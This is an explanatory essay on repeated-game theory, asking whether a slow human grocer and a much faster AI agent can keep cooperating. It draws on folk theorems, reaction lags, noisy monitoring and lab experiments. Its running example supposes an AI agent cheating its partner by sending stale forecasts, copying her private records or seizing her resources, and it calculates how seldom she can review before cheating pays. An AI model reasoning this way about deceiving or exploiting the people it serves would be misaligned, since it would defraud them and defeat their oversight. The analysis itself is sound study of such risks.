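# Cooperation between agents of unequal speed and intelligence in repeated games

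## What keeps two self-interested players cooperating?

Two players who care only about their own returns can cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. Each gives up the gain from cheating today to keep the other's cooperation later. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. In the standard models, the players are much alike.

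Suppose a grocer has a standing arrangement with an AI agent that thinks and acts a thousand times faster than she does. The agent sends her forecasts of what her customers will buy, and she sends it sales records that it can use elsewhere. Both gain from the exchange, but no contract binds them, and either could cheat. The agent could save effort by sending outdated forecasts, and the grocer could keep her real figures private and send invented ones. Whether the arrangement lasts and, if it does, who gets most of the benefit are separate questions, and the agent's speed may matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

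### One encounter

The simplest model of the exchange is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect (here, to cheat) without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the grocer's payoff first.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grocer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Grocer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation to cheat a cooperator (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). If the agent cooperates, the grocer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the agent defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for the agent, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the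 same problem.

Speed does not solve this problem. Suppose the grocer must move first, and the agent sees her choice before it replies. By defecting, the agent still gets 5 instead of 3 if she cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if she defected. It therefore defects, and a grocer who foresees this defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the point to David Hume, who described two farmers who each lose a harvest because neither will help first.

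Repetition helps only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game ends at round 100, they will defect in that round because it can't affect any later ones. Round 99 then can't influence round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely behave this way. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a fixed end from games that might always continue, and described a strategy that makes cooperation self-enforcing in the second kind.

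### The price of cheating

That strategy, now called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Whether the threat deters a player depends on how much they care about later rounds. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a player's concern for future payoffs falls. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the player gives to the next round compared with the current one. If rounds are Δ years apart, δ = e^(−rΔ). At a discount rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 for yearly rounds and 0.9999 for daily ones. A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as discounting, so a 10% chance that each round is the last multiplies δ by 0.9.

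Now compare the two courses open to a player whose partner uses grim trigger. (The single encounter that the players repeat, with the payoffs in the table, is the stage game.)

- Cooperating in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ), which is 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now, and meeting defection ever after, is worth T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ), which is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

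δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

A cheater gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. *Discounted Repeated Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) uses the same payoffs, then raises the payoff for cheating from 5 to 10, which increases the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9.

The threat is also credible. Once the other side has switched to permanent defection, defecting back is the best reply, so neither player has to act against its own interest to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each remains a best reply to the other after any history of play, including histories in which somebody has cheated. Under grim trigger, however, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Shorter punishments can also sustain cooperation,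 but they require more patient players. One round of mutual defection is not enough, because the cheater gains 2 and then loses only 2δ. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means δ of about 0.62 or more.

The grocer weighs her gain from cheating against her own future losses, using her own discount factor, and the agent does the same with its own figures. Neither calculation compares the two players. Cooperation lasts only if neither would gain overall by cheating. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a form of this condition that applies to any stage game. If M is the most that a player can gain by one deviation and m is the least it then loses per round, every player's discount factor must be at least its own M/(M + m). So a difference in speed or intelligence threatens cooperation only if it changes at least one player's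 gain from cheating, the loss that follows, or the weight that player puts on the future.

### Stable does not mean fair

Grim trigger supports the even split of 3 each and many other arrangements. Which ones it supports depends partly on each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the running example this is 1. The worst the agent can do to the grocer is defect, and she can still get 1 by defecting too. No player will accept less than its minmax payoff in the long run, because it can secure that much whatever the others do.

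According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that is possible in the stage game and gives each player more than its minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that this always holds for two players, even when threats must be credible. In their construction, if either player deviates, each holds the other down to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this construction, because mutual defection already gives both players their minmax payoffs and no heavier punishment exists (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*).

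The theorem allows some very lopsided divisions. Suppose a public lottery before each round gives the agent permission to defect with probability 0.6, while the grocer must always cooperate. If either breaks the rule, both defect forever. The grocer then averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 a round and the agent 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Mutual defection would have given them 1 each, so the agent takes 3.2 of the surplus (their combined gain over mutual defection) and the grocer takes 0.2. Although this is a poor bargain for the grocer, she has no reason to break it if she is patient.

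The weaker player has to be more patient than the agent for cooperation to last. When the lottery selects mutual cooperation, she could gain 2 by cheating and would lose only 0.2 in each later round, so her discount factor must be at least 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The agent has more to lose, so a discount factor of about 0.38 is enough to keep it cooperating. Giving the weaker player a smaller share of the gains therefore makes her the one more likely to cheat. But if rounds are daily, ordinary discount factors are well above 0.91, and the unequal split can continue indefinitely.

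Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so we can use the folk theorem to identify which outcomes can last, but not to predict which will happen. Small differences in behaviour can change each player's share of the payoffs. *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter on conditional cooperation, pairs two fixed strategies under the running payoffs.

Suppose two players each respond to the other's last move. The more generous player cooperates 90% of the time after the other cooperates and 30% of the time after the other defects. For the warier player, the rates are 70% and 10%. In the long run, the generous player earns an average of 1.94 a round and the wary player 2.57. Two players who reciprocate can therefore end up with unequal payoffs, both well below the 3 a round they would each earn if they always cooperated. These strategies are not an equilibrium, though, because neither is a best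 reply to the other.

One player can settle which of the many divisions they get by committing, that is, by binding itself to a course of action so that the other must adjust. If the agent could bind itself to the lottery, with permanent defection as the only alternative, a patient grocer would do best to accept her payoff of 1.2. The agent would face the same choice if the grocer could first bind herself to the same lottery with the roles reversed.

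Commitment can also create gains. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* gives the example of a driver waiting for a parking space with another car behind. If the first driver stays put, the payoffs are 3 for the first driver and 0 for the second. If the first driver moves aside, the second can drive past, for payoffs of 4 and 1, or steal the space, for 0 and 3. Without a binding promise, the second driver would steal the space, so the first stays put. If the second driver can make a binding promise to drive past, both do better. Such promises may be easier for software to make than for people, since a program can let its partner read its code.

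### Five kinds of inequality

To call one player "smarter" or "faster" can mean at least five things, and each upsets a different assumption in the standard model.

**Speed of action.** The standard model gives both players one move per round and lets each respond in the next. This still holds if a grocer and a much faster agent trade files once a day at closing time. The agent can think far more between rounds, but it still gets only one move. If the agent instead reorders stock for her every few seconds and she looks at the accounts on Fridays, it can cheat many times before she responds. Whether cheating benefits the agent then depends partly on the reaction lag, the calendar time from a defection to the first response. Conitzer notes that models commonly assume instant punishment. Conitzer and Catherine Moon modeled random networks of players in which news of a defection spreads with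 a delay, and found an abrupt transition between complete cooperation and complete defection.

**Patience.** Textbook treatments usually give both players the same discount factor. But how fast an agent thinks doesn't determine how much it cares about next year, so a fast agent could be more or less patient than a slow one. Unequal patience gives the two players different thresholds for cooperating. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that such players can also both gain by trading payoffs across time, with the impatient one taking more now and the patient one more later. Many of these trades cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient both players are.

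**Ability to observe.** Grim trigger assumes perfect monitoring, in which each player sees every action the other takes. The grocer may be unable to tell a stale forecast from an honest one that turned out wrong, while the agent can check her figures against those of a thousand other shops. Her threat to punish therefore deters less than the agent's, even if their payoffs and patience are identical. She also risks punishing the agent for an honest forecast.

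**Computing power and learning.** The basic theory assumes that any player can work out and carry out any strategy, but a player that can model its partner has options that a simpler player lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program by Li, entered in a rerun of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. For six rounds it played tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It used those rounds to guess which strategy it faced, and then played the best reply. Li's program won, partly because Li had guessed well about the other entrants. Tit for tat, which had won Axelrod's original tournaments, came fourteenth of fifty. Limits on computation can also help cooperation. In a game of known length, players too simple to count to the last round cannot carry out a plan to cooperate until just before the end and then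 defect.

An agent has less reason to cooperate if it can do well without the other player. In the standard game neither player can leave, so one who cheats must stay and take the punishment. If the agent can end the arrangement and earn a payoff elsewhere, the worst the grocer can do is drive it to leave. When leaving pays 2 a round, the minimum discount factor at which the agent will cooperate rises from 1/2 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. At 2.8 a round it is about 0.91, and at 3 no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The agent will then cheat even if the grocer can watch it perfectly and punish it at once.

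The standard model also repeats the same stage game forever, so today's play cannot change tomorrow's payoffs. A lecture on repeated games from MIT OpenCourseWare lists stochastic games as the extension that drops this assumption, letting payoffs depend on a state that the players' actions can change. The grocer's case may well need this extension. If the agent learns from her records how to predict local demand without them, each round she cooperates improves its outside option.

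## Does it matter if both players speed up together?

Suppose the grocer hands her side of the exchange to software as fast as the agent, so the two programs can trade files every second instead of once a day. Neither has an advantage over the other, so we can see what speed does by itself. The effect of the added speed depends mostly on whether each program can see what the other has done.

### Shorter rounds when nothing is hidden

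Treat the payoffs in the table as yearly rates, so that mutual cooperation pays 3 a year however finely the players divide the year into rounds. A shorter round then pays less, but it shrinks all four payoffs by the same factor, (1 − e^(−rΔ))/r. The threshold for grim trigger, (T − R)/(T − P), is a ratio of payoff differences, so this factor cancels and the threshold stays at 1/2. Only δ = e^(−rΔ) changes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it takes these values:

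| Length of a round | δ |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.951 |
| One day | 0.99986 |
| One second | 0.999999998 |

All three are far above 1/2. Rounds would have to last almost 14 years before cooperation failed. With daily rounds, a cheater gains 2/365, or about 0.005, before the other side reacts, and then loses 2 a year forever, which is worth about 40 today. Moving to one-second rounds divides the gain by another 86,400 and leaves the loss almost unchanged.

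Shorter rounds also make unfair arrangements easier to sustain. Under the lottery that gave the grocer only 1.2, her side needed a discount factor of about 0.91, so that deal would break down if rounds lasted more than about 1.9 years. With daily rounds, her side would keep to a similar deal that gave it only 1.0003, compared with the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Speeding up together therefore makes cooperation more stable and widens the range of divisions that can be sustained.

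In this setting, speeding up both players has exactly the same effect as making them more patient. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players must stick to an action, and a shorter delay before they learn what has happened. All three are equivalent when each player sees the other's actions perfectly.

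### A prisoner's dilemma in sixty seconds

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how speed affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Students played in anonymous pairs for 60 seconds and then changed partners, 32 to 36 times in a session. In the fastest version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, saw each other's switches almost at once, and earned points continuously. A second version divided the minute into eight rounds, and a third allowed one choice for the whole minute. All three versions had the same length and possible earnings.

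Players earned 10 points each if both cooperated for the full minute, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. The experimenters varied the other two payoffs. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once they had played 12 games.

| Payoff for cheating / for mutual defection | One choice | Eight rounds | Continuous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 0% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
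| 18 / 4 | 0% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| 14 / 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 18 / 8 | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |
| All games | 0% | 25.0% | 89.3% |

Follow-up sessions used the 18 / 4 payoffs and divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds. With more rounds, it rose almost linearly as the forced delay before a response got shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the level in continuous play.

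The typical pair in continuous play reached mutual cooperation within five seconds and kept it up until the last few seconds. In theory, players should have defected from the start, because everyone knew when the game would end.

To explain this, Friedman and Oprea adapted an argument by the economist Roy Radner. Let L be the reaction lag as a fraction of the minute. A player who intends to cooperate until the end, and defects only in response to a defection, can lose in two ways compared with the best possible reply. The player can earn nothing instead of P during the lag, and can miss the chance to cheat first and gain an extra T − R for the same length of time. The total loss is at most (T + P − R)L. In continuous play the median response took 0.62 seconds, so L was about 0.01, and with the 18 / 4 payoffs the loss was at most 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 points out of 10. With eight rounds, L is 1/8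 and the loss can reach 1.5 points. But a player who defects much too early loses 6 points for each minute of lost cooperation, however fast the players are.

Players who don't mind giving up a very small amount can safely wait, and the faster both respond, the less they give up. With some assumptions about when people stop cooperating, Friedman and Oprea predicted a cooperation rate of 1 − √2·TL/(R − P), which gives 47% for eight rounds, 72% for 15, 86% for 30 and 93% for 60. The medians in the follow-up sessions were close to these figures. The assumptions came partly from the first set of results, and other equilibria would give other predictions, but the follow-up sessions were a real test because Friedman and Oprea already had the formula when they ran them.

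Speed doesn't guarantee that people will cooperate, though. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, had 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each play 23 games with a new partner every time. Players could change their action about six times a second. Some games ended at a known time, after 20 or 60 seconds. Others ended at random, after an average of 20 or 60 seconds.

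| | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

These are average cooperation rates over all games, including the early ones in which people were still learning. The type of ending made no significant difference in the long games, but in the short ones people cooperated more when they knew when the game would end. Earlier experiments with separate rounds had found the opposite, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Players in those experiments also tended to start defecting earlier as they gained experience, whereas players in Bologna learned to wait. In the 60-second games, cooperation finally broke down an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds in the last five.

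Weak incentives can't explain the 52.3%. The payoffs in Bologna give the same threshold of 1/2 as the running example, so if players take a second to react, a game with an expected length of two seconds is long enough to support cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low figure to slow learning. Some randomly ended games lasted only a few seconds, and in those, players earned more by defecting from the start. People who had been through several of these games took longer to discover that conditional cooperation earns more on average. In an extra treatment, the experimenters used the same irregular game lengths but announced each one in advance, and average cooperation was 57.1%. Both the variation in length and the uncertainty about it seem to have slowed learning. Players who interact quickly can therefore easily meet the condition for stable cooperation and still take a long time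 to learn to cooperate.

### Why noise changes the answer

The players in both experiments could see every move. When players can't, speed and patience are no longer equivalent. Abreu and colleagues showed that a lower interest rate always improves the prospects for cooperation, but if the rate is already low, shortening the rounds or releasing information sooner always worsens those prospects.

Suppose neither of the two programs can check the other's data. Both see only whether new regular customers sign up at the shop. Sign-ups come at random, once a week on average if both programs are honest and once every three weeks if either cheats. The programs can deter cheating only by sometimes switching to mutual defection when no one signs up, and they will sometimes do this even when both have been honest.

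We can work out what these false alarms cost. Let q be the chance of an alarm in a round when both are honest, and let kq be the chance when one cheats. If an alarm costs each player C in lost future payoffs, measured in units of one round's payoff, then cheating adds (k − 1)qC to a player's expected losses. This must be at least 2, the gain from cheating. Honest players meanwhile lose qC every round, which is therefore at least 2/(k − 1). The best average payoff they can reach, if both always respond in the same way, is

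3 − 2/(k − 1).

If k is 2 or less, this is no better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

With daily rounds, the chance of seeing no new customer is 87% if both players are honest and 95% if one cheats. A day without new customers is therefore almost no evidence of cheating, so k is only 1.1 and cooperation is impossible. With two-week rounds, the chances are 14% and 51%, k is 3.8, and the players can average 2.28. Four weeks without a new customer is quite strong evidence of cheating, and with rounds of that length the players can average 2.85.

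Two programs that trade daily can't keep each other honest simply by agreeing to judge each other every two weeks. If a customer signs up on the second day, both have already passed the test, and neither has any reason to be honest for the remaining twelve days. With a two-week round, they have to choose how to act before they know the result. Longer delays in reporting help for a similar reason, since players can't adjust their behaviour to evidence they haven't seen.

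The type of evidence matters too. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain that in the model of Abreu and colleagues, frequent action rules out cooperation when the signals are good news but allows a limited amount when they are bad news. Suppose the programs instead watch for complaints about empty shelves, which arrive once every three weeks if both are honest and once a week if one cheats. A complaint is rare in a very short round, but it's still about three times as likely if somebody cheated. So k stays near 3, and the players can average about 2 however fast they trade. These limits apply when both players respond to the signals identically. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that strategies that treat the two players differently might preserve some cooperation even when the signals are good news.

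Cooperation is harder to sustain in their own model, where two firms sell an identical product and would both profit from holding back output to keep the price up. Neither firm can see the other's output, only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random fluctuations that arrive continuously, without sudden events. As the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the firms' best sustainable profits fall to what they would earn without colluding.

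A short round gives noise little time to average out. Overproducing lowers the expected price by the same amount whether a round lasts a day or a year, but the standard deviation of the average price over a round of length Δ is proportional to 1/√Δ. Making rounds a hundred times shorter therefore makes the noise ten times larger. It also divides the gain from one round of cheating by a hundred, which helps deter cheating, but the rate of false alarms per round can fall only about tenfold. With a hundred times as many rounds, the firms would start roughly ten times as many needless price wars each year. When rounds are short enough, the price wars cost more than collusion brings in.

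The firms could try to avoid this by punishing only when the price is so low that honest firms would almost never cause it. A cheater would then rarely get caught, so the punishment would have to be very heavy. But a punishment can't take away more than a firm's future profits.

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example, the interest rate is 10% a year, and sharing the monopoly profit would earn each firm 12.5% more than competing. But if the firms adjust output 100 times a year, collusion can raise their profits by at most 1.5%. Very infrequent decisions also prevent collusion, because a cheater profits for a long time before anyone responds, so the firms do best at an intermediate speed. By contrast, firms that are patient enough can get close to full collusion if the length of a round is held fixed. Two pairs of players with the same δ can therefore have very different prospects for cooperation,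 depending on whether their δ comes from patience or from short rounds.

Payments between the firms don't help either, because the price doesn't reveal who overproduced. If one firm must pay the other whenever the price is low, the firm that would be paid has a reason to push the price down. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem when they first tried to fix prices by setting a target price. When the price fell, they could only blame one another. They then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, which was slower than watching the price but showed who had cheated. Any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less.

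Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the prediction that an intermediate speed is best. At Tilburg University, 96 people played a two-firm game in which they saw only a noisy price. Depending on the group, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that collusion was an equilibrium only for the middle group. Overall cooperation rates, from the fastest group to the slowest, were 24.7%, 25.4% and 20.5%, with no significant differences. The fastest group cooperated most at first, but cooperation declined with experience in both the fastest and slowest groups and held steady in the middle group. By the last two of the seven games, the middle group cooperated most, though not significantly more than the fastest.

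This is weak support for the predicted peak. The comparison with Friedman and Oprea is more informative, because they found a large benefit of speed under perfect monitoring that didn't appear here. But the range of speeds was much narrower here, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

### When only the tempo changes

Speeding up both players equally does not change the game if everything else that depends on time speeds up in proportion. Suppose both players act a thousand times faster, delays shrink by the same factor, and the players' discount rate per calendar year, the rate at which they receive information and the chance per year that the relationship ends all rise a thousandfold. Then rΔ is unchanged, so δ is too, and each round brings as much evidence as before. Every equilibrium remains an equilibrium, with the same division of the gains. This would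 be true of two programs trading in a simulated market that also ran a thousand times faster.

The grocer's software can trade faster, but her customers still shop at human speed. If the programs can inspect each other's files, the customers' slower pace does no harm, and faster trading makes cooperation more secure. If the programs must judge each other by new sign-ups, trading every second leaves them with almost no evidence per round. They could recover some cooperation by acting only once every two weeks, or by arranging to see the sign-up figures only that often. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, cooperation depends on whichever happens less often, the players' chances to act or the arrival of information.

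Keeping to a slow schedule can require enforcement. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that if firms could openly choose how often to adjust their output, they would settle on an intermediate speed. But if they could choose in secret, each would make itself as fast as possible to react to every price movement, and collusion would collapse.

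## What changes when only one player is faster?

In the original arrangement, only the agent is fast. Suppose it acts once a second, while the grocer reviews the records every Friday evening. The records show her everything the agent has done since the previous Friday, so her only disadvantage is the delay. If the agent starts cheating just after a review, it can act about 600,000 times before she responds. At ordinary discount rates, this advantage is worth very little.

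### How late can the response be?

We can derive the answer ourselves by adapting the grim trigger calculation. Treat the payoffs as yearly rates that build up continuously, and let L be the reaction lag in years. If both players always cooperate, the agent's future is worth R/r. If it cheats, it collects T a year until the grocer responds and P a year after that. The period before the response makes up a share 1 − e^(−rL) of the value of a constant stream of payments, and the period after it makes up the remaining e^(−rL). Cheating is therefore worth

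[T(1 − e^(−rL)) + P·e^(−rL)]/r.

Cooperation pays the agent at least as well if

e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example the right-hand side is 1/2, so L can be at most (ln 2)/r. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this limit is about 13.9 years. With Friday reviews, a cheating agent gains about 0.04 before the grocer responds and still loses about 40 afterwards.

The condition does not depend on how many times the agent can act during the lag, because an agent that acts more often earns less from each action, which covers a shorter stretch of time. For the agent, playing against a partner who responds after L years is equivalent to playing a standard game with rounds L years long, so the limit of 13.9 years is also the longest round that could support cooperation when both players moved together. Making the agent a thousand times faster does not change what it can gain by cheating,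 but moving the grocer's reviews from every week to every two weeks doubles that gain.

Speed does matter if it raises the yearly profit from cheating. A faster agent may add little to the gains from cooperation, because the shop's sales are limited, but it might find many more buyers for the grocer's private data. If T rises from 5 to 50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the longest safe lag falls from 13.9 years to ten months. It falls to 29 days if T is 500, and to about three days if T is 5,000.

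The agent can choose when to start cheating, so L is the longest gap between reviews. The grocer needs fewer reviews if they are unpredictable. In the running example, if a review is equally likely on any day, an average of one every 20 years is enough, compared with one every 13.9 years on a fixed schedule. All these figures use the agent's discount rate per calendar year, which would be much higher if its impatience depended on its own subjective time.

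### The slow player's side

If the grocer cheats, the agent notices within a second and defects too, so she gains 2 a year for only one second, or less than a ten-millionth of a point. The same condition applies to her, but with the agent's lag instead of her own, and one second easily meets it. One second is also short enough under the lottery that left her only 1.2 a year. When one player is much faster, whether cooperation is stable therefore depends on the fast player's incentives.

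Friedman and Oprea observed that quick responses remove the temptation to defect. In their continuous games, a player who switched from mutual cooperation to defection nearly always gained less than one cent before somebody switched again. A few players tried defecting for an instant and returning to cooperation before their partner could react. One earned a fraction of a penny this way and repeated it many times, until the partner defected as well. An agent with far quicker reactions could do this more easily, but it gains nothing in the long run if its partner later finds every instance in the records and punishes it.

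The slow player also loses little by trying to restart cooperation, because the fast player responds quickly. If the two have fallen into mutual defection, the grocer can cooperate first, and a willing agent will join her within a second. If the agent cooperates first, it earns 0 instead of 1 until she looks at the records on Friday, a loss of up to 0.02. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, where both sides were quick, 95% of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it.

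### Responding to old news

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) has a theorem with a similar condition. In its model, news of what each player did arrives after a random delay, which can be longer for one player than for the other.

Suppose the grocer and the agent trade once a day, and news of a trade can take up to six days to arrive. They could treat their Monday trades as one game, their Tuesday trades as another, and so on. Cheating on a Monday would then affect only later Mondays, and by the next Monday both players would know what happened on the last one. This delayed-response strategy divides the relationship into seven separate games, which Fudenberg and colleagues call threads, each with rounds a week apart and a discount factor of δ⁷.

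In general, a delay of up to K rounds requires K + 1 threads, each with a discount factor of δ^(K+1). If an arrangement is stable without delays for every discount factor above some threshold, it is stable with delays when δ^(K+1) exceeds that threshold. With the running example's payoffs and a six-day delay, δ must be at least 0.91 a day, and ordinary daily discount factors are above 0.999. If the players trade more often but the news takes just as long, K rises and δ moves closer to 1, so δ^(K+1), the counterpart of e^(−rL) in a game with separate rounds, hardly changes.

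Grim trigger works without threads when the grocer's delay is fixed and known, but threads help when delays are random. A player who responds at once may be punishing a partner who has not yet heard what went wrong and will mistake the response for unprovoked cheating. Waiting gives both players the same information, as long as every report is dated to show which trade it refers to, but the faster player gives up part of its speed. If the delay has no upper limit, or some news never arrives, waiting can't remove all the uncertainty. Fudenberg and colleagues still proved folk theorems for two such cases. In one, two players receive almost perfectly accurate news whenever it arrives. In the other, players see less reliable signals but can send each other messages every round.

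A third player who responds quickly can make up for a slow one. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) gives a three-player example where the threshold for cooperation is 1/3 when everyone sees every move immediately. The threshold rises to 0.414 if two of the players see each other's moves one round late. It never exceeds 1/2, however long the delay, as long as each player's moves are seen immediately by at least one other player. With only two players and the running payoffs, a one-round delay raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71, and longer delays push it towards 1.

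The grocer may also be slow to act on what she knows. In Yoon (2001), *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, players can change their actions only at certain times. The folk theorem still holds, as long as nobody has to wait more than a fixed number of rounds for a turn. A fast player might cheat repeatedly before the others can respond, so in Yoon's construction each further offence lengthens the punishment.

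The proof excludes games in which two players have identical interests. Yoon cites an earlier result by Lagunoff and Matsui that in such games, where the only problem is to coordinate, patient players always reach the outcome that is best for everyone if only one can move at a time.

The timetable can also change the minmax payoff, as Wen (2002) showed in *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves*. Suppose the agent and the grocer each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. If they choose at the same moment, the grocer can win half the time by choosing at random. If the agent can see her choice and then change its own, she always loses. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because she can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 by defecting, whatever the agent sees.

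### When a short lag is still too long

The limit of 13.9 years assumes that the relationship could go on forever. Suppose instead that it may end at any time, at a yearly rate h, for reasons unrelated to cheating. This risk works like extra discounting, so the longest safe lag becomes ln 2/(r + h).

| Average time until the relationship ends | Ending rate h, per year | Longest safe lag |
|---|---|---|
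| No ending | 0 | 13.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 4.6 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 8 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 21 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 17 hours |

Friday reviews are frequent enough for a relationship expected to last a month, but not for one expected to last a day. For short relationships the discount rate hardly matters, and the time between reviews can be at most about 69% of the expected time remaining. The grocer may expect to use the same supplier for years, but if the supplier replaces its agent every month with a new version that has a clean record and cares only about its own payoffs, she should base the limit on one month.

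The calculation also assumes that the stakes are the same every week. If they vary, the agent gains T − R on the stakes inside the lag and loses R − P on everything later, so cooperation is stable only if the lag contains at most (R − P)/(T − P) of all remaining stakes, discounted to the present. That fraction is 1/2 in the running example. If the relationship has no end and the discount rate is 5%, a single week would need to matter as much as 20 years of ordinary trade for cheating to be worthwhile. If the relationship is expected to last only one more year, a week that matters as much as 11 or 12 months of ordinary trade is enough.

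The two players can still cooperate at other times if they agree to suspend cooperation for the critical week and resume it afterwards. They could also split a large deal into instalments, so the grocer can check each one before she sends the next. Neither remedy works if nothing of value follows the critical week.

When everyone knows the end date, a fixed lag covers a growing share of the remaining stakes as that date approaches. This may be why cooperation never took hold when Friedman and Oprea made players wait a quarter of the game before responding. With their payoffs, the limit on this share was 43%. The lag's share was below that limit at the start but above it by the middle.

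The threat of ending cooperation is no stronger when a week of cheating would permanently ruin the grocer than when it would barely hurt her. This is because the reaction-lag condition depends only on what the agent gains and loses, and doesn't include S, her own payoff while the agent is cheating. The agent might still cheat by mistake or because it has misjudged its own interests. If that would destroy her business, worth 200 points, a 1% chance of it each year is an expected loss of 2 points a year, which cancels her gain from cooperating.

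The harm done during the lag may also make her response less effective. Suppose the agent spends the lag copying all her old sales records, and can then earn W a year without her. The condition becomes e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − W). If W is 2.5, the longest safe lag falls to about 4.5 years. As before, no response is quick enough if W is 3 or more. A large one-off gain, such as seizing her resources, has a similar effect. The agent would lose about 40 if she stopped cooperating, so threatening to stop cannot deter a theft worth more than that.

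### Moving second

A fast agent can also wait to see what the grocer chooses before making its own choice. A player can have this information advantage without being able to act more often, and models and experiments in which players move one after another let us study it separately.

Moving in turn doesn't change the threshold for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The player who moves second can still gain T − R by defecting once, and still loses R − P in every later round. The player who moves first has no reason to defect, because the other would see it and defect in the same round. As with the reaction lag, only one player's incentive matters, although here both move equally often.

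The order of moves can still affect what people do. In *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens had 540 people in Valencia play 50 repeated games each, with partners moving either at the same time or in turn. They used six combinations of payoffs and chances of another round. In three, moving in turn raised first-round cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points once players had gained experience. It made no significant difference in the other three, which included the combination with the weakest incentive to cooperate, where almost nobody did, and the one with the strongest, where almost everybody did.

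Ghidoni and Suetens attribute the increase to lower risk. In one version, players earned 40 each for mutual cooperation, 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone, with a 50% chance of another round. If both moved at once, cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 72% sure that the partner would cooperate conditionally. If they moved in turn, the second player saw the first player's choice before choosing. The first player could cooperate with more confidence because the second had a reason to respond in kind. A slow player whose choices are visible may therefore find it easier to start cooperation.

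A player who always sees their partner's move before choosing could undermine arrangements that are stable when both players choose at once. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026) studied this in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, using a leader who moves first in every round and a follower who sees that move before responding. They suggest the follower could also represent a deep learning system or a large language model that can predict its partner's next move.

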